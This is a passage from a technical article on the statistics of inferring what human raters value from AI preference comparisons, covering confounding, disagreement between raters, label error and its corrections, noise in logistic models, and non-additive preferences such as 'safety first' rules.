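Before adjustment for personal characteristics, the apparent influence of the other options was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁰). After adjustment, it was no longer significant for trips to work (p = 0.08) or to the shops (p = 0.36). The result for work is too close to the usual threshold to rule out a real influence, but most of the original pattern evidently arose because different people had different options. In the hotel data, by contrast, the influence of the other options remained strong after the same adjustment, so either it is real or the search details leave out too much about the travellers.

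Weighting is promising for AI preference data when an algorithm picks the pairs, because the company can record each pair's probability when selecting it. Weighting is much harder when people write their own prompts. A question about a rare drug interaction may have practically no chance of coming from anyone but a specialist, so the weights would be enormous or undefined. In the related problem of choosing which model should answer a query, Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough.

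### Pooling raters who disagree

Random assignment would remove these sources of confounding, but not the disagreement between raters. If half the raters have a weight of 0.8 on length and the other half −0.8, the pooled weight is zero even though length matters to every rater. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in its initial experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led preference models to learn spurious correlations, for instance with text format.

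Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or objective. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled data from unlimited, uniformly random pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others.

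Suppose a prompt has three responses: a brief one, a detailed one, and a padded version of the detailed one. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them brief, detailed, padded, and the other 40% rank them detailed, padded, brief.

| Response | Wins against brief | Wins against detailed | Wins against padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
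| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model gives the detailed response the highest score, although most raters prefer the brief one. Without the padded response, which nobody ranks first, the brief one would score highest. When raters disagree, the result can therefore depend on which other responses the system includes. If some pairs appear more often than others, the Borda result no longer applies exactly, and the scores also depend on those frequencies.

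The theorem concerns a model that can give every response its own score. A regression on a few attributes is more constrained, so its weights need not reproduce the Borda ranking, but they have the same difficulty capturing how strongly people feel, because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points from the information, while the rest lose 1 point to the distraction, the average gain is 1.2 points, yet 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant.

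The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if the disagreement about each response is independent and follows the same distribution for all responses. A group that likes length breaks this condition because it values all long responses more than the average rater does, so its disagreements about them are correlated. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, in general, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone when context is hidden, even with unlimited data.

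When groups of raters follow different instructions, a model trained on their pooled data may match neither group's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested preference models trained on HH-RLHF, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

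To detect such mixtures, they had a model estimate a range of values for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. A low share suggests that a hidden factor matters, but an analyst would still have to find out what it is and whether it is also related to the prompts that people write.

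### Comparing within one prompt and one rater

An analyst can avoid part of the problem by comparing only responses that the same rater judged for the same prompt. This removes anything that raises or lowers the value of both responses equally, such as a hard question or a strict rater. It matters most when responses are scored separately. In an example from Frauen and colleagues, a system sends harder questions to a larger model, whose average score then makes it look worse than it is. Comparing both models' answers to the same question for the same person removes the effect of the question's difficulty.

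The analyst can go further by estimating a separate set of weights for each rater and averaging them, so that each person counts equally, however much her pairs differ. In the example of the doctors, this gives the correct −0.08 instead of 0.58. Separate weights also reveal disagreement that pooling would hide. But they are less precise, because most people contribute few comparisons, and the weight on jargon can't be estimated for a rater whose pairs never differ in jargon. If such raters have unusual tastes, leaving them out biases the average again.

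Comparing responses within one prompt and one rater does not remove confounding between attributes that occur together in the text. If the stronger model writes longer and more accurate answers, length and accuracy are still correlated in a single rater's data. The estimates also apply only to the kinds of prompts and pairs that the rater saw. A doctor's choices on clinical questions do not show how much jargon she wants when she asks for a recipe. A rater's objective may also change. If a crowdworker looks for the more helpful response in one session and the more harmful one in the next, a regression on all her choices averages two sets of weights.

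## Errors in attribute labels

The regressions so far have assumed that the attribute labels are correct. A word count is almost always right, but an accuracy grade from a person or a language model is often wrong. Errors in the accuracy label distort the estimated weights on both accuracy and length.

### Random error spreads

Suppose raters care only about accuracy, so its true weight is 1 and the true weight on length is 0. The true differences in accuracy and length between two responses each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The accuracy label equals the true difference in accuracy plus random error unrelated to anything else. Its reliability, the share of the label's variance that comes from true accuracy, is 0.6. A linear regression with unlimited data then gives accuracy a weight of 0.53 and length a weight of 0.24.

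The regression estimates the weight on accuracy from the part of the label that length does not predict. True accuracy contributes 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 to the variance of that part. The error contributes its full variance of 0.67, because length predicts none of it. True accuracy makes up 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.67), or 53%, of the total, so the estimated weight shrinks to 53% of its true value, an effect called attenuation.

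Some of the lost weight reappears on length. Longer responses win more often in this example because they are more accurate, and a regression on length alone would give length a weight of 0.5. The accuracy label accounts for 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.26 of this, and length gets the remaining 0.24. For a true weight w on accuracy, a correlation ρ and a reliability λ, the estimates are

accuracy: w × λ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − λρ²)

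length: w × ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

| Reliability of the accuracy label | Accuracy, correlation 0.5 | Length, correlation 0.5 | Accuracy, correlation 0.9 | Length, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

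In the bottom row, the label is pure noise, so the result is the same as leaving accuracy out. Random label error has the same effect as partly omitting accuracy, and more data does not remove the resulting bias. When the correlation between accuracy and length is 0.9, even an accuracy label with a reliability of 0.9 makes length look half as important as accuracy, although raters ignore length.

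Errors in an attribute's labels tend to shift some of its estimated weight to correlated attributes that are measured better. Length can be measured exactly, so it gains weight when the labels for correlated attributes are noisy. This may explain some of the differences between the two sets of weights that Go and colleagues reported for HH-RLHF. If Flan-T5 scored helpfulness less reliably than GPT-3.5 did, some of the weight on helpfulness would have shifted to related attributes that Flan-T5 scored more reliably.

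A label can also be less reliable in a preference regression than its published reliability suggests, because the regression uses the difference between two responses' grades. Suppose a grader's accuracy scores have a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25 across all responses, which gives a reliability of 0.8. Hard prompts lower the accuracy of both responses, so the true accuracies within a pair are correlated, say at 0.6. The true difference then has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. If the two errors are uncorrelated, their variances add up to 0.5. The difference in grades therefore has a reliability of 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62.

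If the error is random and its variance is known, the analyst can correct for it by subtracting that variance, here 0.67, from the variance of the label and solving the regression again, which returns weights of 1 and 0. To estimate the label's reliability, the analyst can grade each response twice and correlate the grades, but this works only if the errors in the two grades are independent. A language model that grades the same response twice will probably repeat many of its mistakes, and the correlation will then overstate the reliability.

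### Errors that depend on the choice or on length

Random label error is easier to deal with than error that depends on the labeller's preferences. A labeller who already favours a response may give it higher marks even on attributes where it does no better. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and Chen and colleagues cite research on it going back to 1920. The label error is then differential, because it depends on which response the labeller likes, and the labeller's taste is often similar to the rater's.

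Suppose raters value a response at its accuracy plus noise with a variance of 1. Politeness doesn't affect this value and is unrelated to accuracy. A labeller forms the same overall impression as the raters and adds 0.3 times that impression to both the accuracy and politeness grades. Regressing the raters' values on these grades gives accuracy a weight of 0.86 and politeness a weight of 0.16, so an analyst would report that raters reward politeness.

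The halo also makes the regression fit better, because the labels already contain part of the outcome that the analyst is trying to explain. With perfect labels, accuracy would explain 50% of the variation in value, but with these labels the two attributes explain 73%. Random error lowers the fit, so a poor fit can at least serve as a warning of that kind of error.

Errors in attribute labels can bias the estimated weights even if the labeller never sees the rater's choice. This happens when the labeller and the rater both respond to something missing from the regression, such as charm. For example, a language model might label a charming response as more truthful and clearer than it is, and the weights on truthfulness and clarity would then include some of the raters' taste for charm.

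Label error can also depend on another attribute. Suppose a language model treats length as a sign of quality and adds 0.3 points to the accuracy label for each standard deviation of length, with no other error. Raters still care only about accuracy. Since true accuracy is the label minus 0.3 times length, the regression gives the label a weight of 1 and length a weight of −0.3, so the raters appear to dislike long responses.

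If the label also contains the random error from the first example, the weight on length becomes 0.24 − 0.53 × 0.3 = 0.08, which is close to the true value of zero because the two errors happen to offset each other. The weight on accuracy is still 0.53. Removing only the labeller's length bias would leave the weight on accuracy unchanged and raise the weight on length to 0.24, further from the true value.

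People make errors of this kind too. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Hosking and colleagues that people overrate the factuality of assertive responses. In PRISM, participants rated their chosen responses on seven attributes, including factuality and creativity. When Chen and colleagues averaged these ratings for each of 21 language models, the seven averages had a mean correlation of 0.92 across models. Some of this correlation is surely real, since a strong model tends to be better at many things, but the averages alone cannot show how much of it is due to a halo effect.

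### One attribute measured three ways

The PRISM study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the labels. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 participants rated in late 2023. Before chatting, each participant said how important seven attributes were to them. Up to four models then responded to the same opening prompt, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. The median response had 57 words.

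Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were text proxies for the attributes in the survey. The proxy for factuality, for example, was the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words. The other five, including length and refusal language, covered things that the survey had not asked about. The regression was

rating = α + Σₖ βₖxₖ + μ + π + error

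Here α is a separate constant for each conversation, so the regression compares only responses that one person rated for one prompt. The constant μ depends on which model wrote the response, the constant π depends on the response's position on the screen, and each β is the weight on a feature x.

Length had the largest of the twelve weights, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation. Relevance to the prompt was next at 3.69, and refusal language had a weight of −2.14. Cautionary phrases had almost no weight (0.05). In later turns, where participants compared two responses from the same model, the weight on length fell to 1.84.

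The text proxies were poor labels. Chen and colleagues related each feature to how participants later judged the response they had chosen. The factuality proxy had a standardised association of only 0.01 with perceived factuality, compared with 0.09 for length. The proxies for helpfulness and safety did no better than the one for factuality. The regression therefore controlled for a count of numerals and capitals that had little to do with how factual a response seemed. As in the first example, some of the 5.56 points may reflect perceived factuality. The data cannot show how much, because nobody graded the responses for factual correctness.

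The study's main question was whether people reward what they say they value. If they do, a participant who rates factuality as unusually important should give it an unusually large weight. For each of three measures of the same seven attributes, Chen and colleagues let each weight vary with the participant's stated importance and averaged the result over the attributes.

| Measure of the attribute | How they built it | Average coefficient | Standard error |
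|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | One feature chosen to match the survey item | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Lens composite | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict participants' perceptions | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Profile | Other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 | 0.23 |

A coefficient of 0.85 means that when a participant's stated priority for an attribute is one standard deviation higher, the weight on that attribute is 0.85 rating points higher, so it is not a correlation. This is small next to 5.56 but clearly above zero. The third row suggests that measurement is a good part of the reason the first row makes it look as if people have no idea what they want from a chatbot.

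Attenuation probably explains some of the increase from row to row. A profile averages the perceptions of many people, and profiles built from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.35 to 0.83. The lens composites predicted new perceptions only weakly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.12. The gap between profiles and proxies was statistically clear, but the lens composites fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either.

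The perceptions contain information about specific attributes, even if they also share a halo effect. Given the 0.92 correlation, the profiles could have worked only because they all stood for general quality, but two checks count against this. After Chen and colleagues removed general quality from the profiles, the average coefficient was still 0.29, with a standard error of 0.08. When they paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute, the average was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of model.

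Participants' written feedback revealed more about their length preferences than the survey did. Those who asked for shorter answers more often in other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation of such requests. The figure was similar (0.68) when only earlier conversations were counted. These labels also contained errors. Chen and colleagues used word patterns to find the requests, and an independent coder's check suggested that the patterns caught only 22% of the requests for shorter answers. About three quarters of the requests they flagged were real.

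The study also estimated weights for individuals. A statistical model of the whole sample found stable differences between people in the weight on length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers. But when the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights in each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations with stable differences of the estimated size also gave correlations of 0.04 or less. Six conversations are therefore far too few to measure individual tastes, and the low correlation isn't evidence that those tastes are unstable.

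Personal information therefore improved prediction only slightly. The pooled model ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly, and the most useful personal information, which came from written feedback, added 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the linear model with a more flexible one that used no personal information added 1.11 points.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their design is observational, so the weights are associations conditional on the other features. Participants judged the attributes after the conversation and only for the response they had chosen, so they may have been justifying a choice already made. Those judgements cluster near the top of the scale. The comparison of the three measures was exploratory, since the researchers added it after writing their analysis plan. All the responses come from late-2023 models with a cap on length, and 12.9% of them stop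 mid-sentence. For a follow-up, the researchers suggest deliberately varying attributes that are assessed independently.

### How often label errors change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion by trusting a language model's labels. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and several prompts per task. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically right-wing. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more of these sentences than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

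The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. This error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so an analyst who always reported "no difference" would also be wrong half the time. The models missed 31% to 59% of real differences, depending on model size, and false differences were less common. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average.

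By deliberately choosing among the tested models and prompts, a researcher could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and reverse the sign of 68.3% of the real differences. The researchers call the general problem "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is significant. Someone who regresses preferences on language-model labels has the same freedom for each attribute.

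The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones should do better. Baumann and colleagues found lower risks for more accurate models, but labelling performance accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that they could explain, and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. Error rates were highest for results near the threshold of significance, approaching 70%. They also discarded texts on which human annotators disagreed, so labelling may be harder in practice than in their test.

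The label was the outcome in these regressions, but attribute labels are predictors in preference data, so the error rates don't carry over directly. There is still little reason to expect preference regressions to be safer. In a linear regression, purely random error in a predictor shrinks that predictor's weight and inflates others, whereas the same error in an outcome only adds noise.

### Correcting labels with a sample checked by experts

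The most dependable corrections start from a random sample of texts that experts label again. In design-based supervised learning, the researcher decides in advance how likely each text is to enter this sample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for regressions in which the label is the outcome. Each text gets a corrected outcome

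Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

where g is a prediction based on the machine label and other known facts, Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert checked the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of being checked.

Suppose the machine predicts 0.8 for a text, an expert would label it 0, and each text has a 1-in-20 chance of going to an expert. If the expert labels this text, its corrected outcome is 0.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.8) = −15.2. Otherwise it stays at 0.8. Over repeated draws, the average is 0.05 × (−15.2) + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0, which equals the expert's label. This holds however bad the prediction is, so the method needs no assumption about the machine's errors. It does need correct expert labels, known sampling probabilities above zero, and access to the whole set of texts from the start.

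The correction is worth making even for good labels. Without it, labels that were 90% accurate in a simulation by Egami and colleagues produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The gain in precision over using expert labels alone is more modest. In one test on congressional bills, adding machine labels reduced the typical error by 14%, or by 31% when the model had seen five examples first.

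Egami and colleagues state that they built the method for outcomes and that text used as a predictor is a different setting. The settings differ because a linear regression uses the square of each predictor, and the average square of the corrected value above is about 12, although the true square is 0. Such values, used as accuracy labels in a preference regression, would act like extreme random error and push the estimated weight on accuracy towards zero.

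For predictors, the correction has to apply to the regression's equations instead of the labels. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, write out this version. In a linear regression of value on accuracy and length, the equations use three averages that involve the accuracy label. Each kind of error in the earlier examples changes them differently:

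| Average | True | Random error | Halo | Long responses marked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy squared | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Accuracy × length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy × value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.15 |

The analyst computes these averages from machine labels for all comparisons, then uses the expert sample to estimate the error in each average and subtracts it. Apart from sampling error, the corrected equations return weights of 1 and 0 in all three cases, and the analyst doesn't need to know which kind of error was present. If several labels are doubtful, experts can regrade all those attributes for the sampled comparisons. They need to grade both responses in each pair, preferably without knowing which one won, since knowing could introduce a halo into their own labels.

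Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also combines machine labels for all the data with a correction from expert labels. Egami and Shin treat the two methods as one class, whose basic conditions are that the researcher controls which texts the experts see and that the expert labels are right. They write out the equations for a mislabelled predictor only for design-based supervised learning, which they use to represent the class. Power tuning, a later refinement of prediction-powered inference, adds a number that sets how much the machine labels count. Setting it to 0 uses only the expert labels, and setting it to 1 applies the correction as described above. The analyst can use the data to choose the best value, so useless machine labels need not add noise.

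A valid correction doesn't make a small expert sample informative. Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives to the intended rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%. With 1,000 human labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was still about 20%. An analyst who corrects the accuracy label may therefore get a valid interval for its weight that is too wide to support a conclusion.

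All these methods treat the expert labels as true. But experts may disagree about an attribute like politeness, and paying several to settle each case is expensive. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second layer of correction. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and an expert decides the correct labels for a random subset of that sample. The expert's labels are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. The researcher must know both sampling probabilities, and the method treats whatever label the expert procedure would assign as true. In the paper's experiments, when the annotators' labels were informative, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert-labeled cases. The method covers labels used as outcomes, so it would need to be extended to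 correct an accuracy label used as a predictor in a preference regression.

### Using three imperfect labels instead of experts

When no expert labels are available, Egami and Shin propose using debiased inference with multiple imperfect measurements (DMM), which needs at least three imperfect labels for every text. The method covers categorical labels, whether they serve as outcomes or predictors. For preference data, suitable labels would be three different language models' answers to "which response is more accurate?"

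The method first estimates how often each labeller is wrong from how the labellers agree and disagree. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are how often the true answer is yes and, for each labeller, the rates of correct and false yeses. The data are just enough to solve for these unknowns if the labellers make their errors independently and each label contains some information. The analyst must also assume that at least one chosen labeller says yes more often when yes is correct. Otherwise, the solution could have yes and no swapped.

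The error rates then turn each label into a value that is right on average:

M = (label − false-yes rate) / (correct-yes rate − false-yes rate)

If a labeller says yes to 90% of true cases and 30% of false ones, a yes becomes (1 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 1.17 and a no becomes −0.5. True cases then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and false cases average 0. Egami and Shin combine the values from three labellers as

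H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

which is also right on average. The combination has a further advantage over a single M, because small mistakes in one labeller's estimated error rates cancel out. Finally, the analyst writes the regression's equations twice, once as if the true answer were yes and once as if it were no, and mixes the two versions in the proportions H and 1 − H. The equations contain H itself and never its square, so they avoid the problem with corrected predictors described above.

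The method depends on independent errors, but language models make many of the same mistakes. Egami and Shin therefore require independence only among texts with the same true label and the same recorded features. When the label is a predictor, these features include the outcome and the other predictors. In a preference regression, the three models could all favour long responses, or all favour the response that the rater chose, without violating the assumption. A shared bias towards something unrecorded, such as a confident tone, would violate it. It may help to add a numerical summary of the text to the recorded features, choose models from different developers, or use human annotators as one of the three sources of labels.

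A majority vote among the labels is no substitute for DMM. In a simulation based on political advertisements, where the errors were independent by design, confidence intervals based on the majority vote of three labellers contained the true value 1.8% of the time. With 15 labellers, they contained it 54% of the time. DMM's intervals contained it 95% of the time with three labellers.

Egami and Shin also tested the method on real labels in a regression where the label was a predictor, as in preference data. The label recorded whether an online complaint contained an accusation of wrongdoing, and the outcome was whether Chinese officials reported the complaint to their superiors. With expert labels for all 1,412 complaints, the coefficient was −1.04. Labels from three language models, used one at a time, gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39. Combining the three with DMM gave −0.84, while design-based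 supervised learning with 500 expert labels gave −1.28. When they resampled the complaints, the 95% intervals from DMM contained the expert result 86% of the time, compared with 98% for design-based supervised learning and at most 57% for any single model. The DMM intervals were therefore somewhat too narrow. Two of the three language models came from the GPT-4 family, so their errors may well have been related.

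Egami and Shin treat one variable as mislabelled and take the others as correct, whereas a preference regression like that of Sharma and colleagues has more than twenty doubtful labels. Allowing ties also adds a third category, and at least two of the three sources must then be able to distinguish all three categories. A grade from 1 to 10 would require each labeller to make much finer distinctions.

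With three yes-or-no labellers, the assumption of independent errors can't be tested, because there are seven unknowns and only seven independent label frequencies to estimate them from. With a fourth labeller, there are six more frequencies than unknowns, so a poor fit would reveal a violation, although a good fit would not prove independence. A small random sample of expert labels allows a more direct test. Egami and Shin show that such a sample can also correct the DMM equations in the same way that it corrects machine labels, so the result no longer depends on independent errors.

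## Rater noise, thresholds and interactions

Even if a regression included every relevant attribute, perfectly labeled, its weights would still depend on the formula that links attributes to choices. The logistic formula adds up the attributes, so a one-point gain in accuracy counts as much in a poem as in a diagnosis. It also assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. Raters' choices can violate either assumption, and the weights may then differ between datasets even when the raters' standards are the same.

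### Weights in units of noise

Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, explains what a logistic weight measures. Applied to preferences, his model says that a rater forms an impression of how much better A is than B:

impression = Σₖ αₖ(aₖ − bₖ) + τ × noise

The rater picks A if the impression is above zero. Each α is an underlying weight, and τ is the size of the noise, which covers lapses of attention and everything else that the regression leaves out. Dividing the whole equation by τ changes no choice, so the data identify only the ratios

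wₖ = αₖ / τ

A group of raters with twice as much noise will therefore seem to care half as much about every criterion. Suppose experts have the weights from the earlier example, 0.9 per accuracy point and 0.4 per 100 words, and crowdworkers have estimated weights of 0.45 and 0.3.

| Raters | Accuracy, per point | Length, per 100 words | Words worth one accuracy point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.90 | 0.40 | 225 |
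| Crowdworkers, equal noise | 0.45 | 0.30 | 150 |
| Crowdworkers, twice the noise | 0.90 | 0.60 | 150 |

If both groups are equally noisy, the crowdworkers care less about both attributes than the experts do. If the crowdworkers are twice as noisy, they care as much about accuracy as the experts do and more about length. The choices fit both accounts equally well. The ratio in the last column is the same under both, because τ cancels when one weight is divided by another, so the analyst can safely say that crowdworkers value length more relative to accuracy than experts do.

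Showing raters the same pair twice would reveal how much of the noise is inconsistency, since an unmeasured attribute would push the choice the same way both times. How strongly raters care in absolute terms would still be unknown, because choices provide no unit for measuring it.

### Shrinkage from uncorrelated attributes

Leaving out an attribute that is uncorrelated with the others shrinks their weights in a logistic regression, although it does not bias them in a linear regression.

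Suppose one response in every pair is funnier, which adds 1 to its index, and nobody has measured humour. An accuracy point also adds 1, and the more accurate response is the funnier one half the time. When A is one point more accurate and also funnier, its index is 2 higher than B's and it wins 88% of the time. When A is one point more accurate but B is funnier, their indexes are equal and A wins 50% of the time. On average A wins 69% of the time, which corresponds to an accuracy weight of 0.80 instead of 1. The weight is too low because the logistic curve flattens towards the top. Raising the difference between the indexes from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points to A's win rate, while lowering it from 1 to 0 removes 23.

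Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, built artificial data with the same structure, in which IQ and sex both affected entry to university but were unrelated to each other. Adding sex to the regression raised the weight on IQ from 0.80 to 0.99.

If the omitted attributes' total contribution to the index is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the shrinkage is approximately

estimated weight ≈ true weight / √(1 + 0.346s²)

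The constant comes from replacing the logistic curve with a normal curve that nearly matches it. When s is 2, the other weights fall to about 65% of their size. One very strong attribute could contribute that much, and so could four unrelated attributes that contribute 1 each. Mood uses a similar formula with 1/3.29, or 0.304, in place of 0.346. She also simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 cases each, in which the true weight was 1:

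| Standard deviation of the omitted contribution | Approximation above | Mood's formula | Mood's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Both formulas slightly understate the shrinkage. This shrinkage may be considerable in preference data, where raters respond to many unlabeled features. The sycophancy regression mispredicted almost three choices in ten, although some of those errors must come from rater inconsistency.

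This shrinkage affects the ratios between weights less than the weights themselves. If s is 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.4 shrink to about 0.58 and 0.26, and an accuracy point is still worth 225 words. Mood notes that the signs of the weights and their relative sizes within one regression are preserved as long as the omitted influences are unrelated to the recorded attributes. The noise also has to be about equally large in all pairs. If long responses are harder to compare, the weights of attributes that vary mostly among long responses shrink the most.

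Changes in the win rate are also safer. In the humour example, an extra accuracy point raises the average win rate from 50% to 69%, whether or not the regression includes humour. Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, argues that many of the supposed problems are desirable if the probability expresses how certain we can be given the recorded variables. On that reading, 0.80 is the right weight for someone who predicts choices without knowing which response is funnier, but it is too low for someone who wants to know how an individual rater would react to an extra accuracy point.

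### Comparing groups of raters

Allison warns against fitting the same regression to two groups and simply comparing the weights. His example uses 301 male and 177 female biochemists who were assistant professors at American universities. Each published article raised the log-odds of promotion by 0.0737 for men and 0.0340 for women, which raised the odds by about 7.6% and 3.5%. The difference was statistically significant, and men appear to have received about twice as much credit per article.

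However, all the other weights were smaller for women too, at 25% to 86% of the men's. Extra noise would produce this pattern, and Allison had reason to expect it, because women's careers were more varied at the time and unmeasured circumstances may have mattered more. He fitted a model in which the underlying weights were the same for both sexes and only the noise differed, and estimated that the noise was 26% smaller for men. Letting the weights differ as well did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13). When he let only the weight on articles differ, that difference was no longer significant. The original comparison therefore could not settle whether articles counted less for women, though with fewer than 500 scientists in the data, it remains possible that they did.

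A model is not identifiable if all its weights and the noise can differ between groups. Allison's method therefore has to assume that at least one underlying weight is the same in both groups, and the conclusion can depend on which weight is assumed equal. If experts and crowdworkers care equally about accuracy, the crowdworkers' weight on length is 0.6 on the experts' scale, and crowdworkers like length more than experts do. If the two groups care equally about length, the crowdworkers' weight on accuracy is 0.6, and crowdworkers care less about accuracy than experts do.

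Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warns that this method "can have serious problems and should not be applied on a routine basis". He recommends a broader class of models in which the size of the noise can depend on recorded characteristics, which for raters might include experience or time spent reading.

Rater noise can't reverse the sign of a weight, so it can't explain, for example, why the weight on flippant jokes was positive on LMArena and negative in HH-RLHF.

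### When a response must be both helpful and safe

An additive formula lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Suppose a rater doesn't accept such trades and values a response at 1 if it is both helpful and safe, and at 0 otherwise. Let H be 1 if the response is helpful and 0 if not, and define S the same way for safety. The value is then H × S, which is an interaction because the effect of each attribute depends on the other.

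Let h be the share of responses that are helpful and p the share that are safe. By algebra,

HS = pH + hS − hp + (H − h)(S − p)

If helpfulness and safety are independent, the last term is uncorrelated with both. The best additive fit to the value therefore weights helpfulness by p, the share of safe responses, and safety by h, the share of helpful responses. Suppose 60% of responses are helpful, and 95% of responses to ordinary prompts are safe, compared with 50% for adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke harm.

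| | Ordinary data | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 95% | 50% |
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Weight on safety | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The rater is the same in both columns, but an analyst would report that helpfulness matters more than safety in the first dataset and less in the second. Helpfulness is worth 1 to her in a safe response and nothing in an unsafe one, so neither weight on helpfulness describes her. Like an AMCE, the weight is an average that depends on which responses are in the dataset.

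The rater sees no value in a helpful but dangerous answer or a safe but unhelpful refusal. The additive weights from the ordinary data score the dangerous answer at 0.95 and the refusal at 0.60. If a developer used these weights as a reward, the chatbot would learn to prefer the dangerous answer.

The example is simple because it assumes independence. When people make dangerous requests, the helpful responses are often the unsafe ones, so the last term is correlated with H and S. Leaving it out then causes omitted-variable bias, and the weights no longer equal the shares.

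### Thresholds and lexical rules

A rater may want a response to be accurate enough and not care about accuracy beyond that. Suppose a response's value jumps by 1 when its accuracy passes a threshold, and accuracy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The estimated weight on accuracy, which is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, then equals the height of the normal curve at the threshold. The weight is 0.40 if average accuracy is at the threshold, 0.24 if it is one standard deviation above, and 0.05 if it is two above.

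As chatbots improve, more of their responses pass the accuracy threshold, and the estimated weight on accuracy falls towards zero. The same raters would still punish serious errors as harshly as before if a new model started making them, so the fall doesn't show that people have stopped caring about accuracy.

A lexical rule is stricter still. Under "safety first", the rater picks the safer response and considers helpfulness only if the two are equally safe. Marketing researchers call such rules non-compensatory, because no amount of one attribute makes up for a lack of another.

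Suppose each response is either safe or unsafe, and the difference in helpfulness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated to safety. The two responses are equally safe in 90.5% of the ordinary pairs and 50% of the adversarial ones. If the choice is coded as 1 for A and −1 for B, a linear regression gives safety a weight of 1 in both datasets, but gives helpfulness a weight of 0.72 in the ordinary data and 0.40 in the adversarial data. Safety therefore appears to be worth 1.4 standard deviations of helpfulness in one dataset and 2.5 in the other, although this rater would not trade safety for any amount of helpfulness. A logistic regression fails more visibly if the rater never makes a mistake, because larger weights always fit better and no finite weights are best.

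### An ideal length for each task

Raters may also prefer responses of a particular length to longer or shorter ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of task-dependent conciseness uses the squared distance from the ideal level.

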